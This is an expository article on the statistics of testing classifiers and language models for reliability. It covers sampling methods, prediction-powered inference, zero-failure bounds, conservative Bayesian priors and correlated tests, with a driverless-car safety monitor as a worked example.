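*DeepSample* (Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo, 2024), from the same group as DeepEST, compared eight sampling methods on nine image classifiers and two networks that predict steering angles, using 50 to 800 labels and 33,000 test runs. Stratified sampling was among the three most precise methods in 22 of 24 rankings, plain random sampling in 12, and DeepEST in none. Another method first picks a suspicious group and then an image from it, and its estimates jumped whenever it found an image that the network had got wrong with high confidence. The classifiers were 57% to 95% accurate, so errors were common and there was less to gain from searching for them than with a very reliable classifier.

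An independent team, Asgari, Olsthoorn and Panichella (2026), has since repeated the exercise on programs that classify computer code. In *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks*, they tested 13 methods on 17 models with 200 labels. Depending on the task, the typical error was 2.5 to 3.4 percentage points for random sampling and 4.9 to 9.6 for DeepEST. On the task of finding security flaws, DeepEST would need six to eight times as many labels to match random sampling. The two best methods were forms of stratified sampling that spread their groups over the whole range of the warning signal. Their typical error on the security task was 2.8 to 3.4 points, compared with 3.4 for random sampling, so they would save at most about a third of the labels.

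A better signal can reduce the number of labels needed even further. In *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation*, Fogliato, Patil and colleagues (2024) grouped images by the classifier's predicted performance on them and reported gains of up to ten times over random sampling on computer vision datasets.

### Machine labels corrected by human ones

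A second AI model could label the whole pool cheaply, but it would make mistakes. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) describes systematic mistakes by AI judges, such as preferring an answer because of its position, and warns that treating their verdicts as the truth biases evaluations.

Prediction-powered inference uses a small set of human labels to correct for these mistakes. Let I be 1 if the human label shows that the classifier was wrong, and let M be 1 if the machine label does. The estimate is

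b · (average of M over the whole pool) + average of (I − b · M) over the human-labelled images

where b is a number that sets how far the tester relies on the machine. Suppose b is 1 and the machine reports errors on 3% of the pool. If it reports one percentage point too many on the images that people have also labelled, the corrected estimate is 2%. As *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains, the estimate is unbiased for any fixed b, however biased the machine is. The people must label a random sample, or the tester must weight their labels as before.

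In a very large pool, the first average is almost exact, and nearly all the uncertainty comes from the second. With n human labels, the variance is

Var(I − b · M) / n

If b is 1, then I − M is zero whenever the person and the machine agree on whether the classifier was wrong. When errors are rare, the variance is therefore close to d/n, where d is the share of images on which they disagree. With human labels alone, it is close to λ/n. So the machine reduces the number of human labels needed only if it disagrees with people less often than the classifier fails.

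A better choice is b = Cov(I, M) / Var(M), which minimises the variance:

Var(I) · (1 − ρ²) / n

where ρ is the correlation between I and M. The number of human labels needed falls by the fraction ρ², which *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives as a rule of thumb. Suppose a machine notices 90% of the classifier's errors and wrongly objects to 0.5% of its correct answers.

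| Failure rate of the classifier | Human labels needed, best b | Human labels needed, b = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 16% of the usual number | 16% |
| 1 in 100 | 42% | 60% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 86% | 5 times the usual number |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.98% | about 5,000 times |

As the classifier gets better, false alarms outnumber real errors and the correlation disappears.

The same machine labels reduce the number of human labels needed by more when they are used to choose which images people check. At a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, the machine flags about 0.6% of the images, and 15% of the flagged images are real failures. If the tester treats the flagged images as a separate group and divides the human labels optimally between the two groups, the test needs about 15% of the usual number of human labels, compared with 86% when the machine labels are used only as a correction.

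Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, compared the two uses on four collections of text. In three, models from Mistral and Qwen predicted which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. In the fourth, an automatic score rated whether answers were supported by the evidence they cited. In the main comparison, the researchers revealed human judgments for a quarter of the items. After they divided the items into ten groups by machine score, also correcting the estimate reduced its mean squared error by only 1% to 5%. Giving some groups extra labels helped more in some collections, but it made the estimate worse where the machine was confident and human judgments varied. Liu and colleagues recommend starting by sampling each group in proportion to its size.

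Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Active Testing*, combined selective labelling of photographs with machine labels from CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text. They used 500 true labels and measured a score that penalises confident mistakes most heavily, rather than the plain error rate. On CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, an older selective method did worse than random sampling, probably because it predicted the classifier's mistakes poorly. The combined method beat random sampling in all but one case, where a version with b fixed at 1 did about as well as random sampling.

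### A sample without errors

If none of the labelled images is misclassified, the weighted estimate and its estimated variance are both zero, so the usual formula gives a confidence interval from zero to zero. *SignalCount* (2026), a method for counting rare kinds of records, rejects such an interval as a false claim of certainty and uses the zero-failure formula instead. This situation is common with good classifiers. In tests of the most accurate network in the DeepEST study, 18 of 30 small random samples contained no errors and so gave an accuracy estimate of 100%.

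*Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) suggests bootstrapping when labels are few, which means repeatedly resampling the labelled images to see how much the estimate varies. But if the labelled images contain no errors, the resamples won't either.

Labelling mostly suspicious images weakens the bound on the failure rate of images that look safe, because fewer of those are labelled. After 200 random images without an error, the 95% upper confidence bound is 1.5%. If 160 of the 200 labels go to suspicious images, only 40 go to images that look safe, and the bound for those, also without an error, is 7.2%. Images that look safe may make up nearly the whole pool, so the overall bound is hardly better than 7.2%.

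Intervals can also be too narrow when the sample does contain errors. One of Liu and colleagues' procedures used early labels to decide how to allocate the rest, and its 95% intervals contained the true value only 88% to 94% of the time. Ashouritaklimi and colleagues' guarantee for their intervals holds only as the number of labels becomes large.

### Ordinary accuracy and safety targets

For a classifier that fails on about 1% of images, a good warning signal can cut the number of images to label from about 9,000 to 2,000, which may decide whether a hospital can afford the test. But wrong labels matter more in such a test, because a wrong label on an easy image can look like a confident mistake and receive a large weight. The easy group in the example fails on 0.1% of its images, while reviewers did not support 0.15% of the labels in the MNIST test set, so wrong labels could be as common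 as real failures in that group.

The errors a signal misses limit how much it can reduce labelling. Let h be the share of all errors that occur on images the signal rates as safe. If errors are rare and nearly all images are rated safe, measuring these missed errors takes at least about h times as many labels as random sampling would need for the whole pool. A signal that misses 10% of the errors can therefore reduce labelling at most about tenfold. Measuring a failure rate of 1 in a million with a relative error of 10% would still take about 10 million labels, compared with about 100 million under random sampling.

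Choosing which images to label doesn't reduce the number needed for a zero-failure test unless the tester assumes something about the hidden errors. Suppose the claim is a failure rate below 1 in a million, and 95% of the images look safe. All the errors could be among the safe-looking images, so the tester needs about 0.95 × 3 million = 2.85 million of them without an error. All the errors could instead be among the suspicious 5%, so the tester also needs about 150,000 of those without an error. The total is 3 million, the same as for a random sample.

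The tester also needs a large enough pool of images. A fully labelled pool is still a sample of the images from use, so its failure rate differs from λ by chance. If a railway detector misses one obstacle in a million, a pool of a million encounters contains one miss on average. Selective labelling could reduce the work of checking the recordings, but the trains would still have to run for years to collect them.

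## Using prior knowledge: a safety monitor in a driverless car

So far the tester has used only a classifier's answers on test images as evidence. A company that has built and run similar classifiers may know something about the new one before the test begins, and a Bayesian estimate lets the company use this knowledge.

*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) applies the idea to a safety monitor in a driverless car. The main software uses cameras, radar and laser scans to recognise the car's surroundings and plan its next movement. The monitor is a classifier that allows the plan or overrides it. It can fail by overriding a safe plan (a false alarm) or by allowing a dangerous one (a miss).

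Each decision counts as one input. If the monitor allowed a plan, engineers can usually tell from what happened next whether the decision was right. If it braked, a safe outcome doesn't show that braking was necessary, so they have to simulate what the car would have done if the monitor hadn't braked. Salako and Muhammad's illustrative record has 50,000 decisions, all from one software version on dry city streets by day, at junctions with traffic lights. It contains two false alarms and two misses.

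The ordinary frequentist calculation gives a failure rate of 0.8 in 10,000, with a 95% upper confidence bound of 1.8 in 10,000. For misses alone, the bound is 1.3 in 10,000. These are rates per decision, and most plans are safe. If only one plan in 1,000 were dangerous, the monitor would have missed two of about 50 dangerous plans, or 4%.

### A uniform prior saves one image

Bayesian inference doesn't reduce the sample by itself. Suppose a company wants to claim that an image classifier fails less than once in 1,000 images, and its assessor starts with a uniform prior, which treats every failure rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After n images without an error, the probability that the rate is below p is

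1 − (1 − p)^(n + 1)

This reaches 95% at 2,994 images, compared with 2,995 for the frequentist zero-failure test. The uniform prior is worth exactly one correctly classified image.

Another common default, the Jeffreys prior, puts more probability near 0 and 1 and needs only about 1,920 images. It needs fewer because it starts with a 2% probability that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, while the uniform prior starts with 0.1%. This difference doesn't come from any knowledge of the classifier. *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (Zhao, Banks et al., 2020) warns that either prior can make an assessment dangerously optimistic when failures are few or absent, because both add unjustified assumptions.

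### The least favourable prior

In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states one belief instead of a complete prior, such as 90% confidence that the failure rate is at most 1 in 10,000. Many priors are consistent with that belief, and the method uses the one that supports the claim least. Salako (2020), in *Loss-size and Reliability Trade-offs Amongst Diverse Redundant Binary Classifiers*, recommends such partial priors because specifying a complete prior is a "daunting task" and an unjustified one can mislead.

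Let θ be the confidence that the failure rate is at most ε, and let b be the higher rate that the company wants to rule out. A classifier with failure rate x makes no errors on n images with probability (1 − x)^n. The least favourable prior makes an error-free test as unlikely as possible for classifiers with failure rates of at most ε, so it puts all of θ at ε, the highest rate in that range. It also makes an error-free test as likely as possible for classifiers with failure rates above b, so it puts the remaining 1 − θ just above b. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) prove in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that a two-point prior gives the worst case, including when the test contains some failures.

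After n images without an error, the guaranteed confidence c in the claim is therefore

c = θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − b)^n]

Solving for n gives

n = ln[c(1 − θ) / ((1 − c)θ)] / ln[(1 − ε) / (1 − b)]

With b at 1 in 1,000, ε at 1 in 10,000, c at 95% and θ at 90%, this is 0.7472 divided by 0.0009005, or about 830 images.

| Prior confidence that the rate is at most 1 in 10,000 | Images without an error |
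|---|---|
| 95% | 0 |
| 90% | 830 |
| 80% | 1,731 |
| 70% | 2,329 |
| 50% | 3,270 |
| 10% | 5,710 |

An assessor whose prior confidence is below about 56% needs more images than the frequentist test requires, because the method assumes that any classifier that violates the claim does so by the smallest possible margin. An assessor with 95% prior confidence needs no test, since that belief already implies the claim.

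The number of images required still grows in proportion to 1/b, where b is the claimed failure rate, and doesn't depend on the number of pixels. For a claim of 1 in a million, an assessor who is already 90% confident that the rate is at most 1 in 10 million needs about 830,000 images without a failure, instead of 3 million.

A more detailed belief can further reduce the number of test images needed. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) covers the case of an assessor who gives probabilities for several ranges of the failure rate. Suppose the assessor is again 90% confident that the failure rate is no higher than 1 in 10,000, but thinks that classifiers that miss this target usually miss it badly. The assessor gives 8% to rates above 1 in 100 and only 2% to rates in between. If the assessor can justify the 2%, about 100 images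 without a failure are enough, because a classifier with a failure rate above 1 in 100 would probably have failed by then.

### After the first failure

A single error can eliminate the saving. The belief that the failure rate is at most 1 in 10,000 allows a rate of zero, but a classifier that never fails could not have produced the error. The least favourable prior then puts all of the probability θ on a rate of zero, and the guaranteed confidence drops to zero. To avoid this, the assessor also has to state a lower limit for the failure rate. For fatal accidents per mile, Zhao and colleagues suggest 10^−15, since a tyre can fail on a motorway however good the software is.

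The type of failure matters too. Salako and Muhammad compare an assessor who knows whether each failure was a false alarm or a miss with one who knows only the total. Both start 90% confident that the monitor's failure rate is at most 1.09 × 10^−10 and assume that neither type of failure is rarer than 10^−15. If no failure occurs, they need the same number of decisions to reach 95% confidence.

Then the monitor fails once, after about 9 × 10^11 correct decisions. The assessor who doesn't know the type needs roughly 10^10 further correct decisions to get back to 95%, while the one who knows it needs about 10^13, a thousand times as many. If the second assessor had set a lower limit only for the total failure rate, not for each type, no number of correct decisions would be enough.

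The difference arises because a good monitor's failures might be almost all of one type. If the monitor has just missed a danger, the better-informed assessor has to allow for the possibility that nearly all of a good monitor's errors are false alarms. In that case, the miss is strong evidence that this monitor isn't a good one. The other assessor doesn't know that the failure was a miss, so can't draw this conclusion.

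The assessor with less information therefore reaches the claim sooner, even though both used the least favourable prior. Such a prior guarantees a cautious result only for the data and statistical model used in the calculation. When failure types are missing, Salako and Muhammad propose calculating the confidence for every possible division of the failures into false alarms and misses, and reporting the lowest. With four failures of unknown type, that means five calculations.

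The thousandfold gap depends on the extreme targets. A less extreme example uses a claim of 1 in 1,000, 90% confidence in a rate of 1 in 10,000, and a lower limit of 1 in a million for each type of failure. With one error in the test, the same theorems require about 7,000 images if the error's type is unknown and 8,500 if it is known. The frequentist test needs 4,740 with one error, so the belief that saved about 2,200 images in a test with no errors adds more than that when there is one.

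Failure types also matter because a miss usually does more harm than a false alarm. If it does ten times as much, one miss in 10,000 decisions has the same expected loss as ten false alarms in 10,000. Salako proves more generally that, among classifiers with the same expected loss, those that fail least often have the most serious failures.

### Where the confidence could come from

The obvious source of prior confidence is experience with similar systems. In a study of driverless cars, Zhao and colleagues suggest asking what fraction of comparable systems, developed and checked in the same way, turned out to be as good as their developers believed. Suppose a company has built 20 image classifiers, and 18 of them had failure rates below 1 in 10,000. The company might then start with 90% confidence that a similar new classifier will also meet that bound.

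But the company first has to know those 20 rates. Establishing one of them with a zero-failure test takes about 30,000 images, so establishing all 20 would take about 600,000, and that would save only about 2,200 images in the next test. The approach makes sense only if the earlier classifiers have been in use for years and somebody has recorded their failures anyway. Even then, 18 successes out of 20 show with 95% confidence only that the process succeeds at least 72% of the time. If the company starts from 72%, the next classifier needs about 2,200 clean images rather than 830. Retraining can also introduce new errors, so the company needs a reason to expect the new classifier to be as good as the old ones.

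Evidence of how a network was developed is another possible source of prior knowledge. In their safety framework, Zhao and colleagues divide a network's failure rate into three parts: errors that no classifier could avoid because the images are ambiguous, errors due to the choice of network design, and errors due to imperfect training. They argue that careful development aims to bring the last two parts to zero, so evidence of it could justify some confidence that it has succeeded. The idea comes from conventional software, where engineers can sometimes prove that a simple program meets its specification. But nobody can write a comparable specification of what a person looks like in a photograph, and good development practice doesn't translate into a level of confidence such as 90%.

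The study of driverless cars relies partly on simple safety subsystems that may not use machine learning, which makes conventional verification possible. That may support confidence in the whole car, but not in the network that interprets its images. Salako and Muhammad add formal interviews with experts, and accept that the evidence need not point to a single correct value for the prior confidence. They recommend checking how much the conclusion changes with the value chosen. Here, lowering the prior confidence from 90% to 80% doubles the number of images needed.

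Local robustness results could also contribute to the prior, as the safety framework proposes. Zhao and colleagues designed their 2021 cell model partly to supply the prior knowledge that the study of driverless cars had assumed was available. But they warn in the same paper that a classifier that answers "dog" to every picture is perfectly robust and still useless. Robustness supports a reliability claim only where the tester knows the correct label, usually close to images that somebody has already labelled. The cell model's upper bound for the Siemens problem was also far below the measured error, so an assessor who took a prior from it could have started out confident in a false claim. If the labelled images behind the prior appear again in the test, the assessor also counts the same evidence twice.

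Even partial priors are open to the 2021 paper's objection that such prior knowledge is "quite hard" to have. One belief is easier to defend than a whole distribution, as argued in the safety framework, but it still needs evidence. For a target of 1 in 1,000, years of records from earlier classifiers might provide that evidence. For a target of 1 in a million, the assessor would need good grounds, before the test, to believe the rate was perhaps 1 in 10 million, and few image classifiers have a long enough record to provide them.

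### When a clean test lowers confidence

These calculations assume that the results are independent. A monitor that makes ten decisions a second would make 50,000 in less than an hour and a half, and many would concern the same traffic. Salako and Muhammad accept that independence is at best an approximation here.

In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2022) let the assessor doubt that test results are independent. In their model, the chance of a failure depends on whether the previous result was also a failure. If the correlation is perfect, a system gets either everything right or everything wrong, so a system with failure rate b passes the test with probability 1 − b, no matter how long the test is.

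Let φ be the assessor's prior belief that the results are positively correlated. If the assessor rules out negative correlation, the guaranteed confidence after n clean tests becomes

c = θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ − φ)(1 − b)^n + φ(1 − b)]

As n grows, the term for good classifiers shrinks but the last term does not. In the example with 90% prior confidence in 1 in 10,000, a 1% doubt raises the number of images needed for 95% confidence from 830 to about 1,010. Confidence falls below 95% again after about 15,600 clean images, and is 38% after 50,000.

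A classifier that fails once in 10,000 images should fail about five times in 50,000, so a perfect score may mean that something is wrong with the test. Salako and Zhao mention two possible problems: the inputs may happen to be easy, or the checks may overlook real failures. In one of their examples, a system passes 100,000 tests without a failure. If the assessor is certain that the tests are independent, the 99% bound on the system's failure rate is 4.7 in 100,000. If the assessor thinks there is a 0.35% probability that they are positively correlated, the bound is 1 in 10.

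When the system might have no faults at all, clean tests no longer reduce confidence, but confidence cannot exceed θ / (θ + (1 − b)φ). With θ at 90% and φ at 5%, this limit is 94.7%, so the assessor never reaches 95%. A few isolated failures can help because they rule out perfect correlation, but many more successes must then follow. If the doubts about independence are strong enough, no number of successes will suffice.

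Doubts about independence don't always matter this much. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) describes a case where the conservative confidence stays close to the confidence calculated by assuming independent tests.

### Ranges of priors for language models

A language model accepts almost any text, so its input space is also far too large to test exhaustively. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) divides this space into broad domains, such as coding and reasoning, and each domain into subdomains. The paper weights each subdomain's success rate by how often users submit that kind of task, and adds up the results.

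Subdomains in the same domain share a prior with an expected success rate μ and a strength ν, which works like a number of earlier tasks. For given values of μ and ν, the estimated success rate of a subdomain with C successes in N tasks is

(C + μν) / (N + ν)

If μ is 70% and ν is 50, then 45 successes in 50 tasks give an estimate of 80%, while 4,500 in 5,000 give 89.8%. The model estimates μ and ν from all the subdomains in a domain, so results from the other subdomains help estimate the success rate of one with few results. It treats different domains as independent.

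The assessor can use a range of priors for μ and ν instead of a single one, an approach called imprecise probability. For example, an assessor might expect a model to solve 80% to 90% of reasoning tasks and give this belief as much weight as 30 to 100 observed tasks. The method turns such statements into ranges of priors, repeats the calculation for many priors within them, and reports the highest and lowest results.

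Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues tested four older models from OpenAI and Anthropic on two collections of coding tasks and two of reading questions. GPT-4o answered 91% of the questions correctly in one reading collection and 55% in the other. Its overall success rate in reading is about 87% if 90% of the questions in use are of the first kind, and about 59% if 90% are of the second. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, which scored 90% and 84%, the same change only lowers the rate from 89% to 85%.

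The overall ranking is less trustworthy because the paper places GPT-4o a close second, but its own accuracy figures and weights give GPT-4o about 68% and the other three models 80% to 81%.

The researchers also simulated a system with a true success rate of 58.6%. With 1,900 tasks and the true operational profile, the median estimate ranged from 57.4% to 58.2%, depending on the prior. An ordinary Bayesian model with uniform priors gave 57.8%, so the choice of prior made little difference even in the smaller test. With 19,000 tasks, the range of medians shrank to about a tenth of a percentage point, as expected. However, the figures for the larger test contain an error, because the medians all lie below the 90% interval reported with them.

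The method assumes that each task starts in a fresh session. To see how memory might affect the estimates, the researchers asked 300 questions in one continuous session and then recalculated the results with the success rate in that subdomain raised from 91.5% to as much as 94.5%. The estimates rose smoothly. But the experiment doesn't test the independence assumption directly, because the recalculation changed the success rate and didn't model correlation between results. Such correlation would make the estimate less certain.

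Priors had little influence because a few thousand tasks contained hundreds of failures. In a test with no failures, the priors would matter far more, and the ranges chosen for them could determine the result. In the main experiments, those ranges limited the expected success rate before any data to 12/13, or about 92%. That limit is reasonable for models that fail on a fifth of their tasks, but it rules out any prior under which a classifier's expected failure rate is as low as one in 10,000 images.
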